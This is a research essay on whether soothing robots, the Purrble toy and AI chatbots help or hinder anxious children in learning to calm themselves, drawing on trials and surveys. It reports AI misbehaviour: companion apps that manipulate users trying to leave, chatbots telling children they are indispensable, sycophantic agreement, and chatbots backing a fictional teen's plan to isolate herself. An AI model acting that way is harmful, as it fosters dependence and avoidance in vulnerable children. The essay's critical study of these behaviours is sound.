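*Beyond Usability* calls the comparison between keeping and losing the robot a "Withdrawal Test". The idea is useful because children can enjoy a device without learning anything from it. The children who kept Qrobot rated its ease of use at 98 out of 100 on average. But one group still had the robot when the researchers compared the two groups' anxiety. To find out what the children had learned from it, the researchers would have had to take it away from both groups before comparing them.

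At the end, guardians' anxiety scores were about 33 in the group that still had the robot and about 40 in the other group, a difference of about 7.6 points. The published results fit three possibilities, which the researchers could have tested by putting away the remaining robots and testing everyone again a few weeks later. If the robot only calms children while it is there, the scores of those who had just lost it should have risen to about 40, level with the other group. If it had taught them something, their scores should have stayed lower. If the practice argument is right, their scores should have risen above 40, because they had missed eight weeks of practice that the other children got.

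A child who loses a favourite toy may be upset about the toy, so a test on the first day without it would measure disappointment as well as skill in regulating anxiety. Testing children soon after the removal and again some weeks later would show whether any difficulty passes.

Researchers would also have to account for what children do instead. They could ask all the families to add the same amount of shared reading, so extra time with parents could not explain the result. They could then give every child the same mildly upsetting task, such as waiting for a present, and have observers who don't know which group each child is in score how the child copes. Grolnick's six-minute wait would suit younger children, but an eleven-year-old would need something closer to a school test.

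Researchers can learn little about fading by removing a robot suddenly. *Beyond Usability* recommends reducing a robot's role gradually, but no family in the trial tried this. To test it, researchers would need a third group whose robots gave less help as the children improved, before all the robots were taken away. Without that group, a bad result after sudden removal could mean that the children had learned nothing, or only that they needed time to get used to managing alone.

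The effects of years of use are much harder to test. Researchers can't ethically give a child a soothing device for five years to see how badly she copes without it. They could follow children who lose a device because, for example, it breaks or its maker shuts down the service, but families choose whether to replace it, and the most dependent children may be the first to get a new one.

### A toy that the child has to soothe

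Purrble is a soft toy designed to help children get better at calming themselves. Its designers present it to the child as an anxious creature. When a child picks it up, it vibrates like a racing heart. If she strokes it gently, the heartbeat slows, and after about a minute the toy begins to purr. *A Socially Assistive Robot for Outpatient Eating Disorder Waiting‐List Support* notes that the toy has no screen, artificial intelligence or internet connection.

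The toy's designers explain how they think it works in *An In Situ, Child-Led Intervention to Promote Emotion Regulation Competence* (Slovak, Ford and colleagues, 2021). In their theory, stroking the toy first calms the child by drawing her attention away from what upset her and giving her something pleasant to touch. She keeps coming back to it because she feels responsible for it. Over time, they expect her to brood less and start believing that emotions can be controlled. According to *They Don't Come With a Handbook*, the aim is for children to learn to regulate their emotions without relying on adults.

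Purrble, a soothing toy, leaves the child more to do than a tablet or a reassuring chatbot does. She has to notice that she is upset, fetch the toy and slow her movements until it settles. Research on schoolwork suggests that this kind of help is the most likely to teach. But the toy does not fade its help over time, so on the strong reading of the practice argument, it should fail to teach her to calm herself.

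Slovak and colleagues planned a trial that could have shown whether Purrble works for children. They would give either a Purrble or an ordinary toy hedgehog to each of 134 American children aged 8 to 10 with some emotional or behavioural difficulties. Both groups of families would hear the same story about an anxious creature, and neither would know the other group existed. The hedgehog had been more appealing than Purrble in an online test with 200 parents, so Purrble's looks could not explain a better result. Parents would report on their child's emotions every day for four weeks and complete further surveys up to six months later.

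The researchers expected to publish the results in 2022. The trial's registry entry, King's College London's *An In-situ, Child-led Intervention To Promote Emotion Regulation Competence*, lists its status as unknown. In 2026, a team that included Slovak wrote that theirs was the first randomised trial of Purrble's effects, so the researchers apparently never published the children's results. Earlier studies in 25 homes were encouraging but small. In one, children played with an early version for about 75 minutes a day on average, and all of them wanted to keep it longer. This shows how much they liked the toy, and children liked Qrobot too.

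Williams, Rhodes and colleagues (2026), in *A socially assistive robot to support mental wellbeing in LGBTQ+ young people*, studied an older group of 153 people aged 16 to 25 who had thoughts of self-harm. Everyone made a safety plan, which lists warning signs, ways of coping and people to turn to, and half also received a Purrble. About ten weeks later, those with the toy reported fewer difficulties regulating their emotions, by 3 points from a starting score of about 28. About 29% of them had clearly improved, compared with 14% of those with only a plan. Their anxiety was also slightly lower, by 1.35 points from a starting score of nearly 14, but the researchers detected no effect on self-harm.

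This is the best evidence so far that a soothing device can accompany better regulation, and it counts against the idea that such devices always make people less able to cope. The reason for the improvement is unclear. The researchers had expected the toy to work partly by shifting people's attention and making them more hopeful and less lonely, but they found no overall effect on any of these. No one received a dummy toy, and everyone knew which group they were in, so some of the benefit may have come from getting a present or expecting to feel better. Because the toy was presented as an anxious creature, some participants felt guilty about neglecting it.

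The young people also still had the toy when they answered the final questions. The trial's protocol, *Enhancing emotion regulation with an in situ socially assistive robot*, let them use it as much as they liked and keep it afterwards. The children in Slovak's planned trial would have kept theirs too, so even its six-month survey could not have shown how well they could manage without it.

Other trials add little evidence. A small trial of people waiting for eating disorder treatment found no difference in how emotion regulation changed between those with a Purrble and those without. In *Feasibility, Perceived Impact, and Acceptability of a Socially Assistive Robot*, highly anxious university students became less anxious while they had a Purrble, but the study had no comparison group, so their anxiety may have fallen for other reasons, such as the end of exams.

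The students' habits give a hint about fading. About a third had stopped engaging with Purrble by the fourth week, while the others went on using it almost as much through all seven weeks. If those students had been learning to calm down without it, their use might have fallen. But seven weeks may be too short for that, and people also stroke soft toys because it is pleasant. The students who stopped early may have been bored with Purrble or may no longer have needed it.

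## What happens when young people take their anxieties to an AI?

Arjun Sharda, a 15-year-old in Texas, was so scared of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK and whether his average grade would hold up. He told this to the American broadcaster NPR, whose story appears in OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). He did much the same as the eleven-year-old girl does before her maths test, but he asked more than once, so the first answer apparently did not calm him for long.

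The third step of the practice argument is that the AI relieves the child's anxiety every time. This is true only if she takes almost every anxiety to the AI and the AI relieves it. Surveys give a reasonable idea of how often young people take their anxieties to an AI, though their results vary more than the headlines suggest. There is much less evidence on how well the AI relieves those anxieties.

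### Trying one, using one daily, and turning to one in distress

The most widely quoted figure, from Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, is that 72% of American teenagers have used an AI companion at least once. In the full report, *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), only 13% used one every day. According to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, 12% of teenagers had used one for emotional or mental health support.

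The 72% also depends on a broad definition, which includes ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT when young people use them to share feelings or talk about their day (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025, *I am here for you*). The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, used a narrower definition when it surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 in February and March 2026. *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 8% had ever used a product sold as a companion, such as Character.AI, and 4% had done so in the past four weeks. But 78% had used an assistant such as ChatGPT, and half of those had used it for something personal. Most children who confide in an AI are therefore using a product they may first have opened for homework. Only 9% of those who had talked to ChatGPT about personal things did so from the first time they used it.

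Daily use is also mostly about other things. In the Australian survey, 16% of all children used an assistant or companion at least once a day for any purpose. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports on a March 2026 survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17. About 24% used some kind of AI daily, counting the AI summaries in search results. Of the children who used AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it at some point, and 5% did so daily.

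Both surveys give these figures only for children who use AI. Multiplying them by the share of children who do so gives rough figures for all children:

| Age | American children who have discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | Australian children who have chatted with AI about feelings or challenges |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 (Australia: 10–12) | 23% | 14% |
| 13–15 | 35% | 18% |
| 16–17 | 44% | 21% |

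Older Australian children are more likely to have talked to AI about their feelings almost entirely because more of them use AI at all. Among the children who used it, 22% of the youngest group had talked to it about their feelings, compared with 23% of the oldest. An 11-year-old who already uses AI is therefore about as likely to confide in it as a 17-year-old who does, although she probably has more left to learn about calming herself down.

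Children with a diagnosed mental health condition confide in AI more often. Of the diagnosed children in the Australian survey who used AI, 35% had talked to it about their feelings and 39% had asked it for advice about their mental health. This group probably includes many of the children with anxiety disorders, for whom the evidence against constant reassurance is strongest.

### Why the surveys disagree

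Differences between countries don't explain all of the gap in the table, because results also vary between American surveys. In *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025 and found that 12% had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice. Six months later, Common Sense Media got a figure about three times as high. HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* reports that 19.2% of adolescents use chatbots when they feel sad, nervous or stressed. The Jed Foundation (2026), an American suicide prevention charity, found that nearly three in five of more than 5,500 school students had used AI when sad, stressed or lonely.

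Use is growing, but the wording of the survey questions probably matters more. A teenager who complains to ChatGPT about her brother has discussed a personal problem, though she might not call it emotional support. Someone who asks for jokes on a bad evening has used AI while sad, but may never have said so. The Jed Foundation's students also attended schools enrolled in its mental health programmes, so they may not be typical.

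Surveys can miss some of this use too. According to HealthDay, most adolescents who seek mental health advice from AI don't tell their parents. Herbert and colleagues recruited children through their parents, so some children may not have reported their use. Among parents whose child had used a product sold as a companion, fewer than half knew about it.

The most useful figures for the girl's anxieties show how often children discuss their feelings with AI. A child who has done it once and a child who does it every night both count as having used AI for support, but the practice argument applies very differently to them.

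### How many anxious moments reach the AI?

This rough example, based on Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, assumes that every child has twenty anxious moments in a month, spread evenly, and that each time she discusses her feelings with an AI, she is dealing with one of them. The figure of twenty is invented, and only the shares of children in the table come from the survey.

| How often she discusses her feelings with AI | Share of American children aged 9–17 | Anxious moments that reach the AI | Moments left over |
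|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 4% | up to 20 | possibly none |
| Weekly | 7% | 4 to 13 | 7 to 16 |
| Monthly | 9% | 1 to 3 | 17 to 19 |
| Less than once a month | 12% | 0 or 1 | 19 or 20 |
| Never | 68% | 0 | 20 |

The ranges are wide because "weekly" includes children who do it a few times a week. Even a child who takes thirteen anxious moments a month to an AI still has seven to face alone. In the formula for fading fear, with the same learning rate as before, those seven would reduce a fear of 1.0 to about 0.13. On the weak reading of the practice argument, a child needs only some episodes without help, and these children are probably getting enough. Only the 4% who discuss their feelings with AI every day, about 40 children in a school of 1,000, come close to the case that worries critics.

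The example may be too reassuring. An anxious child might have sixty bad moments in a month rather than twenty, and might write to the chatbot several times a day. She may also take her worst fears to the AI and handle only the mild ones alone. Coping with an awkward lunch may not teach her much about coping when she lies awake in dread, so handling sixteen easy moments alone could teach her less than handling four hard ones.

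When Common Sense Media asked children whom they would go to first about feelings or personal problems, 56% chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and only 5% an AI chatbot. So the anxious moments that children don't take to an AI are not necessarily practice at coping alone, because a parent or friend may help instead. If a girl's parents and friends already help with fifteen of her twenty anxious moments, a chatbot that helps with only the other five could leave her with none to handle alone. Those five may well come late at night, when nobody else is awake.

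The example could also overestimate how many chances to practise children lose. It counts conversations about the many feelings other than anxiety that children discuss, and conversations that some children start after they have already calmed down, to make sense of what happened.

The evidence from schoolwork gave little support to the strong reading, that a helper must gradually withdraw. If that reading is right, how often a child seeks comfort matters much less, and a girl who turns to a chatbot four times a month and gets the same full comfort each time would already have a problem.

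### Does the AI bring relief?

PsyPost's *One in eight US adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots* describes an early 2025 survey of Americans aged 12 to 21, some of whom sought mental health advice from AI when they felt sad, angry or nervous. Of those who did, 92% found the advice somewhat or very helpful and 66% sought it at least monthly, according to Psychiatric News' *More than one in eight U.S. youth use AI chatbots*. People who find the advice useless presumably stop asking for it, which would make the remaining users look more satisfied than everyone who has tried it.

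Herbert and colleagues asked Australian children how AI had made them feel. At least some of the time, it had left 62% of users feeling "reassured or proved right", 36% confused, and 20% worried or anxious. These figures suggest that comfort is common but not guaranteed. However, they cover every use of AI, so a child who felt proved right may have been checking a spelling.

The relief may also be brief. The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* (2026) presents research by the company Surgo Health, which found that young people often felt better shortly after using AI, but that the improvement did not consistently last. None of these surveys measured anxiety before and after a conversation, so we cannot tell how much of the relief would have come anyway.

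If the relief is only partial or temporary, the third step of the practice argument is false as it stands, because the AI doesn't relieve the anxiety every time. When the fear comes back, the child has another chance to deal with it herself, but also a reason to ask again, as in the cycle of reassurance seeking. Sharda's repeated question about his chemistry test looks more like that cycle than a loss of all contact with his fear. But worrying about one test doesn't show that he has a disorder, and he also describes using chatbots to make practice questions that he answers himself.

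### What an anxious child reads on the screen

A chatbot could reply in very different ways to the girl who writes that she is going to fail. It might validate her feeling by telling her that tests frighten many people. It might reassure her that she will pass, advise her to look over one topic and then stop, guide her through slow breathing, or suggest that she wake her father. A good reply could combine several of these.

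Advice and breathing exercises leave an anxious student more to do than a promise that she will pass. McKenzie Craig, a 17-year-old whom NPR interviewed, asks a chatbot to help her put her tasks in order when she feels overwhelmed. She still has to do the tasks herself, so the chatbot's help is more like a hint than an answer.

Many children who confide in chatbots seem never to be referred to other people. Among American children who had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, 39% told Common Sense Media that a chatbot had ever given them information about where to get mental health support. The figure was 48% among those who often or sometimes felt lonely. A low figure isn't necessarily bad, because a child who is nervous about a spelling test doesn't need a list of mental health services. It would be more useful to know how often chatbots suggest talking to a parent or a friend.

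*Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (Klein, 2025) describes four months of tests in which Common Sense Media and a Stanford University laboratory tried ChatGPT-5, Claude, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta AI. The testers concluded that teenagers should not use chatbots for mental health advice or emotional support. Companies have since replaced these models. The recommendation also covers teenagers in serious trouble, for whom a bad reply is dangerous, so it is only loosely relevant to a healthy child with ordinary nerves.

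### Agreement and the wish to keep talking

Chatbots also tend to agree with people too much, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. In two experiments with 1,604 people, those who got sycophantic replies about a conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again.

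The experiments were about quarrels, but a similar tendency could matter for anxiety. Suppose the girl writes that she feels too ill to sit the test and should stay at home. A friend might point out that she felt the same last time and was fine once she got there. An overly agreeable chatbot might praise her for listening to her body. That response would be much like accommodation by a parent, and avoiding the test could harm her even if she felt no calmer afterwards.

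Excessive agreement can also make a child more anxious. If she insists that failing will ruin her life, a chatbot that agrees confirms her fear. So sycophancy does not always produce the constant soothing that the practice argument describes. A sycophantic reply depends more on what the child already believes, which is unhelpful when that belief is causing her anxiety.

Some children have also had replies from AI that seemed designed to keep them using it. Among Australian children who had used AI, 8% told Herbert and colleagues that it had tried to keep them talking when they wanted to stop. Another 5% said it had suggested that it was the only one who really understood them, and 4% said it had suggested that they wouldn't be OK without it. This last message is close to the opposite of fading, in which a parent reduces help while expressing confidence that the child can manage.

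These are children's recollections, and some may have mistaken a routine follow-up question for an attempt to keep them from leaving. Even so, 4% of users is worrying, because no child should get such a message from a helper. The message could turn the AI into a safety signal even for a child who had been coping well.

### Warm replies and plain ones

Kim and colleagues tested how a chatbot's manner affects young people. They showed two written conversations, in random order, to each member of 284 pairs of American parents and their children aged 11 to 15. In both conversations, a student was upset because classmates had ignored their ideas in a group project.

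One chatbot used a relational style. It spoke as "I", expressed feelings and promised support, for example with "I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." The other used what the researchers called a transparent style, which was kind but more factual, and mentioned that AI doesn't experience feelings. The conversations were almost the same length, and each ended with the student planning to speak to the group the next day.

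The children more often preferred the relational chatbot, while parents were more likely than children to prefer the transparent one. The children rated both on scales from 1 to 5:

| Children's average rating | Relational style | Transparent style |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

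The two styles differed most in emotional closeness. Kim and colleagues conclude that children found them similarly helpful, but this is hard to reconcile with the averages, which differ more for helpfulness than for trust. If children do find the relational style more helpful, fewer of them might listen to a chatbot that a company had made plainer for safety reasons.

Children who preferred the relational style had poorer relationships with family and friends, and more stress and anxiety, than those who preferred the transparent style or liked both. This fits the idea that children turn to a warm chatbot for something they lack elsewhere. The finding also means that the most anxious children may be the ones most drawn to a chatbot that promises always to be there.

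The experiment measured first impressions, not dependence, since the children read someone else's conversation for a few minutes and did not chat with the bot themselves. The chatbot's style was also not the only difference between the two conversations, because the student with the transparent chatbot admitted to being nervous about seeming annoying and the other student did not. And 58% of the children had used an AI companion app, which suggests they were unusually familiar with such products.

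A chatbot can also be warm without constantly soothing. Neither chatbot promised that the classmates would listen. The relational one told the student it would be supportive "no matter what happens", which is closer to the photograph of a loved person in the fear experiments than to the coloured square that meant no shock was coming. It also encouraged the student to go back and face the group, as a parent acting as a safe haven would. The promise to be available at any time is doubtful under the practice argument, because it gives the student no reason to expect ever to manage without the chatbot.

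### Teenagers who felt they relied on AI too much

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, studied what young people write about their dependence. They collected posts from 260 Reddit communities and used an AI model to pick out those probably written by 13- to 17-year-olds. They took 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts and grouped them by topic. They paraphrased the examples they published to protect the writers' privacy.

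Availability was a large part of the appeal. One writer valued getting support when needed, without waiting for an appointment or permission. Another found it easier to describe panic through a role-play scene than to explain it directly to someone. A third practised romantic conversations with a chatbot and then found the confidence to tell a crush. This is roughly what scaffolding is meant to achieve, since the practice led to doing the frightening thing with a real person.

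Other accounts were much darker. One person used a companion almost every day while giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. Another kept choosing the chatbot over revising for imminent exams. Some felt guilty about leaving a character that acted upset when they went away, even though they knew it was not real.

The most relevant account comes from someone who woke to find the site down and had a panic attack. The outage was an accidental test of how the writer coped without the AI, but the panic may have been about losing a valued companion rather than being unable to calm down. People who aren't upset by an outage are also unlikely to post about it.

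The study can't show how common any of this is. The researchers searched for posts that combined words about attachment with words about distress or overuse, so they were bound to find many unhappy users. Nobody verified the writers' ages. In a check of 1,000 posts, the AI model's classifications of which were by teenagers matched the reference labels 91% of the time, but those labels were also judgements from the text. The posts do show that some young people describe losing control of their use, so the worry does not come only from adults.

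### Are the children who confide in AI worse off?

At least in the American surveys, young people who use AI daily or for emotional support are lonelier on average. The Jed Foundation found that students who used AI for emotional support, for companionship or when upset were lonelier, had poorer mental health, and had a greater history of suicidal thoughts and behaviour. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. Daily users rated their happiness at 7.9 out of 10 on average, and children who never used AI rated theirs at 8.5.

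An unhappy child has more reason to look for comfort, so the link would exist even if AI had no effect. Kayla Anderson, who leads research at the Jed Foundation, told NPR that her data can't show which came first. Children's answers about where they would turn first give some support to the idea that unhappiness leads them to use chatbots. Among children who rated their happiness at 6 or lower, 16% would take their feelings to a chatbot before anyone else, compared with 2% of the happiest. Chatbots seem unlikely to have caused all of that difference, although a survey taken at one time can't rule that out.

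Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data from other research suggest that children with worse mental health seek out AI, and that using it may then make their problems worse. That would match the two-way pattern between tablet use and young children's tempers. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to follow the same children for months and check whether changes in AI use come before changes in mood. Even then, a divorce or a lost friendship could change both AI use and mood.

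If AI use turned out to make children lonelier, that would be serious. But, as with the robot trial, it would support the worry that machines replace people rather than the worry that children lose practice at managing their anxiety.

### What happened when researchers assigned people to chatbots

People who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't, a problem that randomised trials can avoid. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person both a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or anything they liked).

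People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers did not assign anyone to heavy or light use, although press reports often present this finding as the trial's result. Participants chose how long to spend, and those who were already lonely or drawn to the chatbot may have chosen longer. This part of the study is correlational, much like the surveys, though it followed the same people for a month.

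The randomised comparisons had smaller and more mixed results. People assigned personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but they tended to be less dependent on the chatbot. That lower dependence is evidence against the idea that confiding in an AI itself makes people dependent. Voice seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence at first, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Everyone had a chatbot, so the trial could not show whether having one is better than having none.

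The study also had little to do with calming down. The personal conversations followed set topics, whether or not the person was frightened at the time. Four weeks is short for an adult with decades of practice at regulating emotion, and even a clear result could not have shown what happens to a child who is still learning.

In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz and colleagues tested Therabot, a chatbot built for treatment and trained on examples of therapy conversations. They studied 210 adults who had symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Half got Therabot and the rest were put on a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms had fallen more in the Therabot group, and the difference remained at eight weeks.

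Therabot, like the soft toy Purrble, counts against the idea that a soothing machine always leaves people less able to cope. But its makers designed it to use methods from therapy, which ordinary chatbots may not follow. People on a waiting list also know they are getting nothing yet, which may make a treatment look better by comparison. The participants could still use Therabot during the second four weeks, so we can't tell from the lasting improvement how they would have managed without it.

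### When the AI is not there

None of these surveys or trials took the AI away from children and measured how well they calmed down. Common Sense Media came closest, by asking children how hard it would be to go a month without AI. Among those who used it, 20% thought it would be somewhat or very hard, as did 42% of daily users. But the question covered homework and entertainment as well as comfort, and children may be poor judges of how they would cope.

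The children were more specific about schoolwork. Of those who used AI for homework, 16% said they had difficulty starting or finishing it when they couldn't use AI. A survey could easily ask a similar question about whether children find it hard to settle when they are upset and can't reach the chatbot. The answers would still be only the children's own opinions, but they could be compared with how the children coped before they had a chatbot.

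Age limits provide a better opportunity to study what happens when young people lose a companion. Some of those in Namvarpour's study had lost one because its maker restricted access for minors, and one said that the app had helped with mental health problems until then. When a company makes such a change, every user under the limit loses the same product at about the same time, however dependent they are. Researchers who had measured children's anxiety beforehand could see whether it rose, for how long, and whether it rose most in those who had used the companion every night. Many would move to another chatbot, so the researchers would have to record that too.

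## Where does the comparison with parents and teachers fail?

Critics who apply the idea of scaffolding to AI companions base their idea of good help on parents and teachers. Some of the ways a chatbot differs from these adults support the critics, because they make a child more likely to lose practice at regulating anxiety, but others make this less likely. The chatbot's lack of a body could have either effect.

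### A helper that never sleeps

The girl's father goes to bed at eleven, works late on Thursdays and gets tired of hearing the same question, so she has to face some of her fears alone, although nobody planned it. A teacher has thirty other pupils and passes the class to someone else every summer. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) compares the things people become attached to, and lists constant availability as typical of objects, pets and AI companions but not of humans.

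Suppose she is anxious twenty times in a month and asks for comfort fifteen of those times. If her father misses 40% of those requests, roughly the share of crying episodes that the Dutch mothers ignored, she copes alone six times after asking and five times without asking, or eleven times in all. With a chatbot that always answers, she copes alone only five times. In the formula for fading fear, five times would still bring a fear of 1.0 down to 0.24, so they may be enough. The greater risk is that she now gets practice only when she decides not to ask, and a very anxious child is the least likely to decide that.

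This supports the practice argument, but a parent's gaps are not ideal either. A sleeping father can miss a panic attack as easily as passing nerves. The mismatches that Tronick thought were good for babies were brief, and mother and baby soon repaired them. A chatbot can also have gaps, if her phone dies or her parents keep it in the kitchen overnight.

### Need or habit

Suppose two girls each type "I'm going to fail" to an AI companion. One is crying, while the other has typed it every night for a month and would be asleep in ten minutes anyway. A father in the room could probably tell the two cases apart, and he would know whether his daughter had slept badly or passed her last five tests.

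But parents don't always look for habits. For *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) showed parents and developmental psychology experts real conversations between young people and AI characters. Parents tended to react to a single alarming message, while the experts looked for patterns over time, such as sustained dependence. A chatbot that stores past conversations may have a better record of how often the girl asks than her father does.

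But that record leaves out her successes, because she sends no message on nights when she settles by herself. Her father might hear about those nights at breakfast. Sensors could fill part of this gap. *MEM-STRESS* (2026) describes a four-week study of a stress-management chatbot that combined summaries of earlier conversations with body measurements from a ring. Such a ring might show that her heart rate had already slowed before she wrote, but not that she had quarrelled with her best friend at lunch.

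A helper can't reduce its help in response to successes it can't detect, which matters on the strong reading of the practice argument. It hardly matters on the weak reading, because she gets practice on her nights alone whether or not the chatbot has a record of them.

### Who gains if she stops asking?

A father who needs sleep before work has a good reason to want his daughter to settle by herself, but the maker of a companion app may lose a customer when she does. De Freitas points out that these apps typically make money from engagement, and describes an audit of five major companion platforms. All five used emotional manipulation when people tried to leave, with messages such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" These tactics kept people engaged for longer.

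De Freitas suggests that such messages work by making users want to look after the companion. If so, a child who leaves gives up her own comfort and also abandons a character that seems to need her. Some parents also make their children feel guilty for growing up, but unlike the companies that sell companions, they don't earn money from it.

The motive is weaker for companies that make general chatbots, which most children who confide in AI use. A girl who no longer needs ChatGPT at bedtime may still want it for homework. If her family pays a flat monthly fee, each extra message uses a little computing power without bringing in more money. The motive is stronger for companies that sell AI companions. SickKids' *The Rise of AI Companions*, a briefing from a Canadian children's hospital, describes the companions' enhanced memory and emotional affirmation as deliberate ways to encourage repeated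 use.

A company's motive makes it less likely to leave a child to cope alone unless someone gives it a reason to, but the motive doesn't show what its product does to children.

### She chose to ask

The controlling parents in Perry's study stepped in without being asked, whereas a chatbot mostly waits for a message. To send one, a child has to notice that she is afraid, decide that she wants help and put the fear into words. Seeking help is a way of regulating emotion, as when an adult phones a friend after a bad day.

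A chatbot may also make asking for help easier. In a series of studies, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) found that people were less afraid of being judged after getting support from AI than from a human, and that this improved their well-being. A boy who is ashamed of his fear of dogs might tell a chatbot before he tells his father. But telling a chatbot doesn't teach him that he can admit a fear to a person and be all right.

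Asking is a skill only if the child can also choose not to ask, and for some people with OCD, asking is itself a compulsion. What the child asks for also matters, as the experiment with fractions suggested. The practice argument is therefore weaker for a girl who tries to calm herself before asking what else she could do, but nearly as strong for one who reaches for the phone as soon as she feels nervous.

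### The test still takes place

An accommodating father can help his daughter avoid what she fears by telling the school she is ill, crossing the road when they see a dog, or calling another girl's mother to end a quarrel. A chatbot may soothe her all evening, but she still has to sit a test the next morning. She then finds out what happens when she faces it, which is what exposure therapy relies on. For fears that school and family life force a child to face, this difference weakens the practice argument considerably.

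A chatbot can still encourage her to avoid things. Children and Screens, an organisation that advises parents about digital media, describes an experiment in which the psychiatrist Andrew Clark posed as a troubled teenager to ten AI products. Nine supported a fictional depressed girl's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month without seeing anyone. Her parents can overrule bad advice, so it has less effect than a phone call to the school, but they can only overrule it if they know about it.

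Fear of other people is an exception. A boy who dreads parties doesn't need anyone to cancel them, because he can stay at home and talk to a chatbot instead. In the same guide from Children and Screens, the psychologist Anne Maheux describes a possible loop in which anxious young people avoid others, prefer the chatbot's company, and become more anxious because they no longer face what frightens them. Meng and colleagues proposed much the same idea, a "comfort trap", for the penguin robot. Neither idea has been proven, but the AI both soothes this boy and makes it easier for him to stay away from parties.

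### Words she can keep

Thompson's toddler calmed herself by repeating her mother's promise to come back. A child could do the same with a chatbot's words if they contain a method, such as asking, "What is the worst that could happen, and what would you do then?" She can ask herself that question in the exam room without her phone, and it gives her more to use than "You'll be fine."

Practical methods also seem to comfort people better. The University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026) summarises five studies of everyday support in which AI matched humans and sometimes did better. Support from either was better when it included specific guidance that the person could act on. This is encouraging, although people can find advice helpful at the time and forget it within a week.

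Children may also learn bad methods from a chatbot. According to SickKids, they are less likely to challenge an AI's answers, or to clear up a misunderstanding, than they are with a person. A parent also probably has two or three phrases that a child will hear for years, while a chatbot may word its advice differently every night. If repetition helps a child recall a phrase in a panic, the parent's phrases may be easier to internalise even if the chatbot's advice is better, but nobody has compared the two.

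### When nobody is sitting on the bed

Some children have no adult to comfort them when they are frightened, so without a chatbot they would have no co-regulation at all. They have already had plenty of practice at being afraid alone, but nobody has shown them what to do about it. The argument that soothing deprives children of practice is weakest for them, provided that the chatbot teaches them how to handle fear.

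The review *Early life stress and development* cites evidence that support from other adults or friends may reduce some effects of hardship in early life. This gives some hope that a substitute helper can do good, but those substitutes were people. In an experiment described in UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, students reported less negative mood after chatting with an AI than after writing a short journal entry. But two weeks later, only those who had texted another student were less lonely. Li, one of the researchers, suggests that people also need the chance to give support. De Freitas notes that the students had briefly met their texting partners in person, which may have given the human partners an advantage.

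A girl without a responsive adult may gain the most from a chatbot's comfort, but she is also the most likely to take every fear to it, and nobody at home would notice if she did.

### Can comfort work without a body?

When the girl's father sits on her bed, he may calm her body as well as her thoughts. Researchers call it social buffering when another person's presence reduces someone's physical response to stress, as *Social buffering by siblings in childhood and adolescence* explains. They often study it with the Trier Social Stress Test, in which people give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of an unsmiling audience. The researchers then measure cortisol, a hormone that usually rises under stress.

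In *Instant messages vs. speech* (2011), Seltzer, Prososki and colleagues gave a children's version of this test to 68 girls aged 7 to 12. Afterwards, each girl either saw her mother, talked to her by phone, exchanged instant messages with her, or stayed alone for fifteen minutes. Half an hour after the test, cortisol had fallen below its starting level in the girls who had seen or heard their mothers. These girls also had more oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. In the girls who had exchanged messages, cortisol was above its starting level by about as much as in those left alone.

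A chatbot's words seem unlikely to lower a child's cortisol if a mother's typed words can't, but these mothers' messages differed from a chatbot's. The mothers often typed slowly, and some of their messages were about dinner, whereas a chatbot replies immediately and at length, and many chatbots can now speak. Seltzer and colleagues thought the girls might have looked for comfort and not received it, or might have found it odd to message a parent when upset. No stranger phoned any of the girls, so the experiment can't show whether any kind voice would help or only a familiar one. The groups were also small. Judging by the published statistics, the cortisol comparison included only 54 of the girls.

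Typed messages from a loved person can affect the body. Hooker, Campos and Pressman (2018), in *It just takes a text*, had men send scripted messages to their girlfriends shortly before a similar stress test. Among the 75 women, those who received dull messages, such as "It's cold in here", had lower blood pressure during the test than those who got no messages, though their blood pressure also took longer to return to normal. Supportive messages, such as "You'll be fine :)", did not lower blood pressure during the test. Dull messages may have helped because they reminded the women of their partners without reminding them of the speech, much as a photograph of a loved person calmed people in Hornstein's fear experiments. If so, a chatbot's reassuring words might do little for a child unless she has become attached to the chatbot.

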